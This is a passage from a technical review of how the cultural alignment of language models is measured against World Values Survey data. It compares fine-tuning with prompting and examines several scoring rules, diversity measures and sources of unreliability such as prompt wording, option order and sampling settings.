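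The main objection to fine-tuning used to be its cost. Tao and colleagues wrote that it required resources few people had, citing national projects in Sweden and Japan. LoRA adapters have largely removed this obstacle. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned Bielik, a Polish model, on fewer than 1,200 question-and-answer pairs in under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. Its distance from the human answers fell by 16.8 per cent, and its results improved for all five targeted groups, although the largest errors were then in other groups.

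Fine-tuning can also have only small side effects on general ability. Xu and colleagues found that after training with CultureSPA, Llama 3's score on a broad test of knowledge went from 67.6 to 67.7, while its score on school mathematics fell from 79.3 to 77.9.

Cultural fine-tuning also consistently raises cultural alignment scores. Zhang and colleagues, who call it the "de facto paradigm", fine-tuned six models on WVS answers, and all six improved, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points.

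The score itself probably contributed to the popularity of fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues compare the majority answer $a_i$ in a country with the model's answer $r_i$ on each of $N$ questions:

$$S = \left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - r_i)^2}}{D}\right) \times 100$$

where $D$ is the largest distance possible. Anyone who has downloaded the survey can calculate this in minutes for any model and any of dozens of countries. CARE, by contrast, needed native speakers to rate answers. A score of this kind lets researchers put a new method in a table beside the untrained model and older methods, and show that it is better. The survey also supplies training data in the same format as the test, which suits supervised fine-tuning particularly well. The comparison is only valid within one scoring rule, however: 68 on Xu and colleagues' scale does not mean the same as 68 in soft accuracy.

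### How much does training add to a prompt?

Xu and colleagues' own results show that prompting deserves more of the credit than it usually gets. These are their averages for Llama 3 8B over 18 countries:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No country in the prompt, no training | 62.29 |
| Country in the prompt, no training | 66.22 |
| Country in the prompt, with training | 68.01 |

The prompt added 3.93 points and training another 1.79, so more than two thirds of the improvement came from the prompt. The 1.79 points are for the better of two trained versions, whose training data came from a longer prompt that asked the model to consider how the target culture relates to others. The basic version of CultureSPA scored 67.29 with the ordinary prompt. The untrained model scored slightly higher with the longer prompt, at 67.50, and training then raised that score by less than 0.3 points.

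Training still has some value. The version that scored 68.01 improved on the ordinary prompt for 16 of the 18 countries, and by almost five points for Nigeria. When the prompt also included examples from the survey, basic CultureSPA raised the score from 67.66 to 69.11. Mistral 7B gained more from training than Llama 3 did. Comparing a trained model only with an unprompted one would greatly overstate these gains.

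The results also weaken the argument that a trained model needs no prompt. CultureSPA's joint model needs a prompt specifying which of the 18 countries to answer for, and Zhang and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models full persona prompts. Only a model trained for a single culture can work without a prompt, but someone then has to choose the right model for each user. A developer who knows the user's country could just as well name it in a system prompt, an instruction that users normally don't see.

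### What the training data lack

Prompting, steering and CultureSPA all rely on the model already having the relevant knowledge. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) argue that models often lack this knowledge, because developers train them on less and less cultural material as training proceeds. They had a language model label 5.6 million texts from ten datasets as cultural or not. Cultural material included facts about a culture, its social norms, preferences and biases, and general references to things such as food and holidays.

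| Stage of training | Dataset | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% |
| Training on preferences | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Training in reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The share of cultural content drops after pre-training mainly because the later datasets contain far more mathematics, code and science. Sahu and colleagues worry that a model trained intensively on these subjects may forget some of what it learned earlier about cultures. The exact shares are uncertain because human annotators often disagreed about what counted as cultural, and because the sample of CulturaX gave smaller languages much more weight than they have in the full dataset. But the drop is too large for these problems to explain.

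Adding languages does not solve the problem by itself. As Sahu and colleagues added languages to a dataset, it covered more places, but the share of cultural content stopped growing. They cite a similar result for finished models. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared models with WVS answers in four languages and found no link between a model's ability in a language and its cultural alignment.

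This argument applies more to prompting than to fine-tuning as a whole, since methods such as CARE add new information from native speakers. It also suggests that a few hundred survey answers are a poor substitute for cultural material in the earlier stages of training.

So far, survey results show little sign that models built for a particular region do better there, as we would expect if the training data are the problem. Wedgwood and colleagues compared their four large models with three regional ones, again asking for predictions. On the three Arabic-speaking countries, the Arabic model Jais moved away from the survey results by 0.022, while all four large models moved closer, by between 0.036 and 0.121. YandexGPT gained 0.010 on Russia, compared with 0.081 for GPT-5.4. Airavata, a Hindi model, gained 0.031 on India, about the same as Claude but far less than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Jais and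 YandexGPT had only eight billion parameters each, so their size may have held them back more than their training data did.

Chinese models do not match Chinese respondents especially well either. Czolgowski and Iyasele found that Qwen3 4B was further from Chinese respondents than from Slovaks or Americans, although they tested only the question about God. In Luther and Brown's study, the two DeepSeek models were the furthest from China's scores when no country was named.

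A model's origin can still affect its answers. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found distinct cultural perspectives in ChatGPT and the Chinese ErnieBot. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models prioritize autonomy in their answers, while Chinese models prioritize harmony. These findings are compatible with the survey results, since a Chinese model's answers can favor harmony more than an American model's and still differ greatly from those of people in China.

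## What kind of answer does an alignment score reward?

Cultural alignment scores compare human survey data with a model's single answers, its average answers, or the whole distribution of its answers. Which answers score well depends on the comparison used. When people who fit the same description disagree, a model gets the highest single-answer score by giving the same answer for all of them, but the highest distribution score by varying its answers in the same proportions as theirs.

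### Agreement between single answers

The simplest score is exact match, the share of cases in which the model chooses the same option as the respondent. Soft accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues use, adds partial credit on ordered items. If the respondent chose option $y$ out of $K$ ordered options and the model chose $\hat{y}$, the model earns

$$\text{SA} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{K - 1}$$

On an unordered item it earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

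*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) used both scores to compare four models with respondents in Egypt and the United States. The models' ranking depended on the score. For Egypt, with English prompts, Llama 2 came first under soft accuracy and AceGPT, a version of Llama 2 with further training in Arabic, came third. Under exact match, the two swapped places.

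Both scores treat the respondent's answer as the only correct one for that persona. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) objects that this answer is only one sample from a range of plausible answers, since even the same person may answer differently on another day.

### The best answer to give for everyone

Suppose a share $p_k$ of the people who fit a persona choose option $k$. A model given no information about the respondent beyond this persona chooses option $k$ with probability $m_k$. The model's expected exact-match score is $\sum_k m_k p_k$, a weighted average of the human shares, so it cannot exceed the largest share, $p_{\max}$. The model reaches this maximum by always giving the most common answer.

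A faithful sampler is an ideal model that draws each answer at random with the frequencies found in the human group, so that $m_k = p_k$. Its expected score is the sum of the squared shares:

$$\sum_k p_k^2 \;\le\; p_{\max} \sum_k p_k = p_{\max}$$

If 70 per cent of a group think freedom matters more than equality and 30 per cent think the opposite, a model that always answers "freedom" scores 0.70. A model that answers "freedom" 70 per cent of the time and "equality" 30 per cent of the time scores only 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, although its answers match the group's split exactly.

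On ordered items, soft accuracy rewards the median, which is the middle answer when the group's answers are put in order. If a model starts by giving the lowest option for everyone and moves up one option at a time, each step brings its answer closer to everyone who chose a higher option and further from everyone else. A step therefore improves the score only while more than half of the group is above the model's current answer.

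One item in Zhang and colleagues' study asks how much people trust those of another nationality. Of the human respondents, 53.8 per cent chose "trust somewhat", 26.9 per cent "do not trust very much" and 15.4 per cent "do not trust at all", which leaves 3.9 per cent for "trust completely". Moving from "trust completely" to "trust somewhat" brings the model closer to 96.1 per cent of them. One more step would bring it closer to 42.3 per cent and further from 57.7 per cent, so the best answer is "trust somewhat". Its expected soft accuracy is

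$$1 - \frac{0.039 \times 1 + 0.538 \times 0 + 0.269 \times 1 + 0.154 \times 2}{3} \approx 0.795$$

Always answering "do not trust very much" scores 0.743, while the faithful sampler, which reproduces human opinion exactly, scores 0.725. Always answering "trust somewhat" scores higher than either, so soft accuracy alone cannot explain why nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned models settled on "do not trust very much".

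The median can also differ from the most common answer. In the Andorran results on interest in politics, the most common answer was "somewhat interested", but the median was "not very interested". Always giving the most common answer would yield a soft accuracy of 0.672, compared with 0.711 for always giving the median and 0.617 for the faithful sampler.

Forecasters face the same problem. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best forecast is the median under absolute error and the mean under squared error. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a "pessimist" predicted 0.05 every day, while a "statistician" knew the process behind the prices and predicted their true expected value. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a much higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07). Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance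 either how their forecasts will be scored or which quantity to report. A prompt containing only "answer as this person" specifies neither. The model could reasonably give the most typical answer or draw one at random, and soft accuracy favours the typical one.

These constant answers can match or beat language models. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested 16 models on 10,000 World Values Survey answers from 12 countries to six questions. Always giving the most common answer to each question matched 52.6 per cent of respondents, about the same as GPT-4o. Using the most common answer in each country matched 63.2 per cent, more than any of the models, even though this method treats everyone in a country as giving the same answer. Ziaei calculated the most common answers from the test data itself, which gives them an advantage over the models.

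The way researchers obtain a model's answers can also hide variety. Zhang and colleagues switched off random sampling, so even a model that had learned exactly what share of people choose each answer would give only its most likely one. Wang and colleagues show that this model would have the same accuracy as one that gives the most common answer a probability of 1. AlKhamissi and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt but kept only the most frequent one, which also favours the most common option.

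### Distance between group averages

Other scores combine the answers to several questions into a position for the whole group and compare the positions. They use the Inglehart–Welzel map or Hofstede's dimensions, whose values come from average answers to a questionnaire. If $a_j$ is the model's value on dimension $j$ and $b_j$ the country's, the distance between them is

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{J} (a_j - b_j)^2}$$

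with $J = 2$ for the map and $J = 6$ for Hofstede. Tao and colleagues' distance of 4.10 between GPT-4o and Jordan is of this kind. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) uses the map to evaluate fine-tuned regional models, and *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses the same coordinates for models and survey results to compare them across several survey waves. Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, built a test on Hofstede's dimensions and applied it to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

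Some researchers also check whether a model ranks a group's priorities in the same order as the group does. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) does this for the ten values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, because a model could rank them correctly and still exaggerate the importance of all of them.

Comparing averages does not penalise a faithful sampler, but it does not reward the sampler's variety either. On a scale from 1 (trust foreigners completely) to 4 (do not trust them at all), the human average is 2.54. A model would have the same average if 48.7 per cent of its simulated people chose 1 and 51.3 per cent chose 4, although four fifths of the real respondents chose one of the two middle options.

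*Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites Inglehart's finding that the two axes of the map explain 71 per cent of the variation among societies. This supports using the map to compare countries. But the figure describes differences between countries, so even a perfect position on the map does not show how much people within a country disagree.

### Distance between distributions

The Wasserstein distance compares all the shares at once. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the number of steps it moves. On an ordered scale, Czolgowski and Iyasele calculate it from the cumulative shares $F(k)$, the proportion of answers at option $k$ or below:

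$$W_1(P, Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

Dividing the distance by its largest possible value, $K - 1$, gives a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting this number from 1 gives a similarity score, where 1 means a perfect match.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2 \frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

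Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 to 1, and papers often report 1 minus JSD. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it ignores the order of the options. If every person in a group trusts foreigners completely, a model that always answers "trust somewhat" and one that always answers "do not trust at all" both get 0 under 1 minus JSD. Under Wasserstein similarity, they get 0.67 and 0.

The table shows how four ways of answering the trust item score under each rule.

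| Model's answers | Exact match | Soft accuracy | Wasserstein similarity | 1 minus JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "trust somewhat" | 0.538 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.718 |
| Always "do not trust very much" | 0.269 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.473 |
| Faithful sampler | 0.387 | 0.725 | 1 | 1 |
| Each option equally often, at random | 0.250 | 0.635 | 0.872 | 0.891 |

Under soft accuracy, "trust somewhat" scores seven points out of 100 higher than the faithful sampler, but under Wasserstein similarity it scores more than 20 points lower. A constant answer gets the same score under both rules, because the work needed to spread it out to match the respondents' answers is the sum of its distances from them. Even blind guessing beats the constant answers under both distribution scores, because it includes some of every opinion.

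The constant answer's Wasserstein similarity of 0.795 also seems high for a model that erases all disagreement. Such a score means little without simple comparisons like those in the table, and it depends heavily on the formula. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found high agreement between models and human experts when measured as 1 minus JSD. On the same data, a score based on the chi-square statistic, which heavily penalises errors on rare answers, was lower and ranked the models quite differently.

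A model can also get a good distribution score while making an error that matters to the user. If a model gave the four trust answers shares of 5, 38, 41 and 16 per cent, its Wasserstein similarity would be 0.945, but those shares would wrongly indicate that most people distrust foreigners. *RADIUS* (2026) found that improvements in a distribution score often coincided with picking the wrong leading answer, and recommends checking the distribution and the leading answer separately.

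A national distribution also doesn't show who gave which answer. A model could reproduce Andorra's percentages perfectly while swapping the answers of young and old people. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) therefore separately measures a simulation's overall distribution, its predictions for individuals, and its relationships between characteristics and answers. It warns that a method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

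### Proper scoring rules

Researchers often have only one respondent for a detailed persona, so they cannot compare distributions for that persona. They can still reward variety if the model states a probability for each option instead of choosing one. A scoring rule then assigns a penalty $s(f, y)$ based on the stated probabilities $f$ and the respondent's answer $y$.

The rule is proper if no other forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true shares $g$:

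$$\sum_y g_y\, s(g, y) \;\le\; \sum_y g_y\, s(f, y) \quad \text{for every } f$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasting the true distribution gives a better expected score than any other forecast. Soft accuracy is not proper, because a model whose forecast matches the true shares can raise its expected score by putting all its probability on the median instead.

Two common strictly proper rules are the logarithmic score, $-\log f_y$, and the Brier score, $\sum_k (f_k - o_k)^2$, where $o_k$ is 1 for the option the respondent chose and 0 for the others. On the trust item, a model that predicts the true shares has an expected Brier penalty of 0.613. The penalty is 0.750 if the model assigns each option a probability of 25 per cent, and 0.924 if it assigns "trust somewhat" a probability of 100 per cent. In the last case, the expected logarithmic penalty is infinite because the model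 assigns zero probability to the answers that 46.2 per cent of respondents gave.

Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, discuss a rule for numerical outcomes that also suits ordered answers, the ranked probability score:

$$s(f, y) = \mathbb{E}\,|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X - X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the model's distribution. The first term is the average distance between the model's answer and the respondent's, which soft accuracy also penalises. The second term subtracts half the average distance between the model's two draws, so that the score no longer penalises uncertainty too heavily. On the trust item, the faithful sampler's expected penalty is 0.82 − 0.41 = 0.41. Always answering "trust somewhat" has an expected penalty of 0.62, because the second term is zero when the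 answer never varies.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues apply the same test to distances between a model's distribution and a sample of observations. A distance between averages passes, but it is not strictly proper, because any distribution with the right average scores equally well, including that of the divided society above.

The Wasserstein distance fails the test when the sample is small, because it then favours models with too little spread. With one respondent, it equals the error in soft accuracy. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) reports a small experiment in which training on this distance with one observation at a time led a model to put most of its probability on a single value.

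The problem shrinks with more respondents. Czolgowski and Iyasele require at least ten per persona. On the trust item, a model that gives the true shares would have an average Wasserstein similarity of 0.909 when compared with random groups of ten people. A model that gives shares of 0, 60, 30 and 10 per cent would score slightly higher, at 0.916, although it leaves out everyone who trusts foreigners completely.

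Changing the scoring rule does not always change which method scores better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four prompted models with simple statistical predictions based on respondents' country, age, sex, education and whether they lived in a town. On 16 World Values Survey questions, the models matched respondents' answers 11 to 22 percentage points less often than the statistical predictions did. The models also did worse when near misses earned partial credit and under proper scoring rules, so harsh scoring of near misses or uncertainty does not explain their poor results.

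### Two measures of variety

Zhang and colleagues report a diversity score alongside alignment. It is the average disagreement between a model's answers for personas from different countries:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - \text{SA}(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)\,\right], \qquad \text{country}_i \neq \text{country}_j$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$ are the model's answers to the same question for two personas. A model that gives one answer for everyone scores 0. The human respondents score 37.9 out of 100. This also means that using the answers of a random person from another country in place of each respondent's own would earn an alignment score of about 62, so an alignment score in the sixties does not require much knowledge of a particular country.

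Ziaei measures the spread within each country by dispersion retention:

$$\sigma_r = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the model's answers}}{\text{standard deviation of the human answers}}$$

Ziaei calculates dispersion retention for each question in each country and averages the results. A value of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and 0 means it gives everyone in a country the same answer. A model that gave every Nigerian one answer and every Australian another would show some diversity on the other measure, but its dispersion retention would be 0.

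Low dispersion retention can also result from the limited information in the personas. The average answer of people with the same persona is the best single guess a model can make, but Ziaei estimates that a model that always gave it would have a dispersion retention of only about 0.31.

A high diversity score or dispersion retention does not prove that a model's answers are realistic, because random answers also vary. On a four-point scale, a model that picks each option equally often has a diversity score of 41.7, compared with 27.5 for a model that draws its answers from the human shares on the trust item. The first model's dispersion retention on that item is 1.40. A model could even get a perfect dispersion retention of 1 by guessing for 46 per cent of personas and answering "trust somewhat" for the rest.

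Stereotypes can also raise the diversity score by exaggerating the differences between countries. Chen and colleagues found similar exaggeration among demographic groups. In one American example, politics explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in people's answers but up to 67 per cent of the variation in a model's.

Zhang and colleagues warn that more diversity is not necessarily more realistic, and Ziaei's results include an example. Ziaei asked GPT-4o to state a probability for each answer and then drew answers from those probabilities. Human respondents nearly all agree on how important family is in their lives, but the model's answers to that question had twice the spread of theirs.

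## How reliable are the scores?

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bathroom scales that always show three kilograms too much are reliable but not valid. Cultural alignment scores have problems with both. Trivial changes to a test, such as reversing the order of the answer options, can move a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Even a perfectly repeatable score would measure only agreement with a survey, which covers just part of a culture.

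### Stability, extrapolation and steering

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests three assumptions behind claims that a model is aligned with a culture. It uses five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A result is stable if it does not depend on incidental details of the test. The researchers took 180 opinion questions with answers from 15 countries. They listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked models for either an option's number or its full text. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of the countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

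They also tested stability in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated them. The researchers varied whether the model compared two letters or rated each alone, whether it had to give reasons, how many points the rating scale had, and whether the model acted as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. Each change significantly shifted the ratings on at least three of Hofstede's six dimensions. The change of role is the least convincing test, since a manager and an applicant may reasonably value different things in a letter.

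Extrapolability means that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then by every smaller set of dimensions, and compared the groupings. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping at close to chance level. This happened with both the human data and the models' answers, so the problem comes partly from culture itself. A model that matches Jordanians on religion may not match them on work or authority.

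Steerability means that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. The researchers divided the distance between the models' answers and the human answers by the average distance between countries. The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues and 1.94 with prompts that software had optimised. Both ratios are above 1, so on this measure people from another country would be a better stand-in for Nigerians than a model told to answer as a Nigerian. But the ratio probably exaggerates the failure, because the models gave single answers, and if each country's answers are averages, they lie closer together than single answers do.

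The answer format can even determine a study's conclusion. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose whose lives to save and concluded that it valued lives differently by nationality. When Khan and colleagues gave it a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again favoured some countries. With a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair. The model may still be biased, since a neutral option also lets it avoid the question, so neither format is enough on its own.

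### Noise compared with differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad measured how large such instability is compared with the differences between models. They asked their 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, using 30 versions of the system prompt. These combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" and "a typical person". They also repeated one prompt with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. For each model $m$ and question $q$, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

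$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation of a model's answers across seeds plus the standard deviation across prompts. Its denominator is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. For Mistral 7B on the importance of God, rated from 1 to 10, the ratio is (2.26 + 3.74) / 1.90, or about 3.2. Mistral's answers varied far more across seeds and prompts than the models' average answers differed from one another.

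Three of the 120 model-question pairs had too few answers to calculate a ratio. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the other 117 pairs, including 14 where it was above 2. The results varied widely between models, and larger models were not always more stable.

| Model | Median ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
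| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

Claude's figures are minimums because the researchers could not vary its seed and recorded its sampling noise as zero. Its answers still depended on the prompt. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude answered 25 of 29 alternative prompts differently from the first prompt.

Mistral moved 2.4 units on the map when only the tone of the prompt changed. By comparison, naming a country reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the survey results by 0.85 units in Tao and colleagues' study. Changing the tone moved Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11 units, so some models are much less sensitive to tone than others.

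The general lean towards Western positions replicated. With the neutral prompts, the average position of the ten models that could be placed on the map was only 0.39 units from the GPT average that Tao and colleagues reported. The evidence is therefore much better for this broad pattern than for any one model's exact position.

The ratio adds the two standard deviations, which overstates the total noise if they are independent. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares instead would lower GPT-4o-mini's ratio for national pride from 1.18 to 0.86, and fewer than 49 pairs would have a ratio above 1. The ratio also depends on how much the 12 models differ. If they all gave nearly the same answer, even a little noise would produce a high ratio.

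For the same reason, the ratio does not directly test whether fine-tuning improved a model. That test compares one model before and after training, so some of the noise may cancel out. If a combative prompt lowers both scores by three points, the gain stays the same. But training may change how the model responds to tone, so researchers need to measure the gain under different prompts.

### Answer order, sampling and refusals

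Option order affects some models much more than others. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) tested Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, on 193 World Values Survey questions. It compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a set of LoRA adapters trained on Reddit posts by groups such as Germans or older people. Reversing the options moved the average answer by 0.13 to 0.30 on a 0-to-1 scale, because the model favoured options near the end of the list. This happened with both methods, so the bias probably comes from the underlying model.

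In contrast, *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in language models, reports an average change of 0.03 points on its rating scale, too small to distinguish from zero, but an average over several models can hide shifts in opposite directions. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models to estimate the percentage of people choosing each option. Shuffling the options barely affected which countries a model matched best, with correlations between 0.97 and 1.00. But a correlation would also stay high if every country's score fell by three points. Presenting the options in both orders is an easy precaution, which the software described in *QSTN* (2025) automates.

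Scores also depend on sampling settings. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026), Mistral 7B explained its reasoning before answering 143 survey questions. With random sampling, its answers had a mean squared difference of 0.022 from American averages, similar to the differences between Western countries. When it always chose the most likely next token, the difference was 0.188, more than twice the largest gap between any two of the countries studied. Libovický found that this measure needs about 100 samples to stabilize, while most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

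Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, can affect the score more than the training does. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 brought OpinionGPT 3.1 points closer to the survey answers on a 100-point scale. At 0.9, the temperature Williams and colleagues chose for their main comparison, OpinionGPT was only 2.1 points closer to the survey answers than persona prompts were.

Refusals are concentrated on the most divisive questions, so leaving out unanswered questions removes some of the largest differences between cultures from the score. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer about abortion or homosexuality to any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT gave none about national pride. Refusals also complicate comparisons, because a fine-tuned model that starts answering these questions is scored on a harder set of questions than the original was. Fine-tuning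 can also produce more unusable answers. They made up 5.5 to 14.4 per cent of OpinionGPT's answers, depending on the group, compared with 5.1 to 6.2 per cent for persona prompts.

### The language and age of the survey

People answer the World Values Survey in their own languages, but researchers often test models in English. Nguyen and Ahmad tested even Chinese models and AceGPT in English. Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested the effect of language for ten countries, using the survey's own translations. Switching from English to Chinese raised the models' average alignment with China from 81.2 to 83.7 out of 100, and switching to German raised alignment with Germany from 84.1 to 86.1. Alignment was higher in the survey's language than in English in over 82 per cent of the 240 comparisons across models, countries and types of prompt.

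However, Wedgwood and colleagues found almost no benefit from using the local language alone. They asked for one answer per question, while Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked for percentages, which may explain the difference. Either way, a score measured in English may not apply to a user who writes in Chinese.

The age of the survey data also affects how reliable the scores are. Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with the last three survey waves and found the closest match with the seventh, though only for countries the models already matched well. If opinion has changed since the seventh wave, a model that reflects the change will score lower. Nguyen and Ahmad add that a model could pass all their checks and still represent today's population poorly.

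### Who decides what counts as culture?

Better prompts and more samples would make the scores more reliable, but not necessarily more valid. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, argue that researchers rarely justify their definition of culture and use a substitute, such as nationality or survey values, to collect training data and build tests. "Culturally aligned" then just means "similar to the test data", and nobody has shown why that similarity matters.

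Orlowski and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink is a message. Similarly, two people may give the same survey answer for different reasons. Orlowski and colleagues conclude that alignment is a property of individual conversations rather than of a model, and recommend studying real conversations and asking users from different cultures for feedback. This is a strong objection to treating a survey score as a measure of culture. But their alternative would be slow, and they don't explain how to use it to compare two models.

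Most scores also leave out the relationships between answers, which are part of culture. In many societies, for example, religious people are more likely to hold traditional views of the family. OpinionGPT matched answers to individual questions better than persona prompts did, but it was worse at reproducing how answers to different questions varied together across groups. The correlation with the human pattern was 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for persona prompts, where 1 would be a perfect match.

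*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) used a survey in which people in nine countries named the artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the free-text answers into 11 categories plus "other". Each country's profile was the share of mentions in each category. Food accounted for 14 per cent of mentions in France but 1 per cent in India. The researchers then asked three models to describe each culture, collected 425 responses per model for each country, and recorded which categories each response mentioned.

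The models tended to cover everything roughly equally, while people had clear priorities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched people less well for countries culturally further from the United States, but Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such trend. The three models' errors were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.97, which MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues attribute to a shared bias from training.

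A simpler explanation is that every long response may mention nearly every category, which would give all the models similar, flat profiles that differ from the human profile in the same way. The human profiles are also questionable. Architecture and physical spaces made up 45 per cent of mentions on average and religious rituals only 3 per cent, perhaps because Gemini often classified temples and shrines as architecture. The researchers also chose the categories used to classify what people said in their own words.

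### What a gain of one or two points would need

Many reported gains are small. For example, CultureSPA raised Llama 3's score by 1.1 points, and Libovický's review lists that study as sampling one answer per question. Averaging over 18 countries removes some of the noise, but researchers can't tell how much remains from a single answer to each question. A gain this small can still be real if both versions of the model are given exactly the same test. To show that it is, researchers need to repeat the test, vary the prompts and report an uncertainty interval for the gain.

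With random sampling, about 100 answers per question is a reasonable minimum, and comparing whole distributions may take several hundred. Williams and colleagues drew 500. Training is also partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so researchers should train the model several times.

More samples don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the wording of the prompt. Suppose the average gain is 1.5 points, and it varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval then depends on the number of wordings:

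| Wordings tested | Interval for the gain |
|---|---|
| 3 | −3.5 to 6.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 to 2.9 |
| 30 | 0.8 to 2.2 |

Three wordings, the number Zhang and colleagues used, would not be enough to show that this gain was above zero.

The choice of questions also adds uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues' 34,720 comparisons come from only 31 questions. If the gain varied between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would be about 3.7 points either side of the average, however many people answered. This matters for claims that a model has moved closer to a culture in general, rather than only on those 31 questions.

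Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out questions with a ratio above 1 when interpreting a model's cultural position. That would make the score more stable, but it would often remove the question about abortion, which has the highest median ratio, and so change what the score measures. Khan and colleagues suggest that researchers publish their test plan in advance, as many social scientists do. Otherwise, a team that tries 30 wordings could report only the one with the largest gain.

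## Does cultural fine-tuning narrow the range of a model's answers?

Cultural fine-tuning narrows the range of a model's answers, at least when researchers look only at its single most likely answer to each question. Two studies from September 2026, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Ziaei, measured accuracy and variety before and after fine-tuning on World Values Survey answers. In both studies, every model trained with SFT or DPO moved closer to the survey answers but gave less varied answers than before. The loss of variety was severe in the first study and moderate in the second. However, a third study found that with enough training data, the probabilities a model assigns to the answers can become as varied as the answers people give.

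### One answer for fourteen countries

Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train six open models, each with four to nine billion parameters, on the answers of 20 respondents from each of 14 countries. They chose the respondents so that the answers varied. Each model was trained on the resulting 24,324 examples once. They also trained a second version of each model without the American and Australian examples, which left 20,643, to see how much these two mainstream Western countries influenced the result.

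The paper states that training and test data are separate, but not whether the researchers split them by person or by question. The size of the data suggests a split by person. Twenty respondents, 31 items and three wordings make 1,860 examples, exactly the number for Morocco, and the other countries have slightly fewer because some answers were missing. The models had therefore probably seen every test question during training, with other people's answers.

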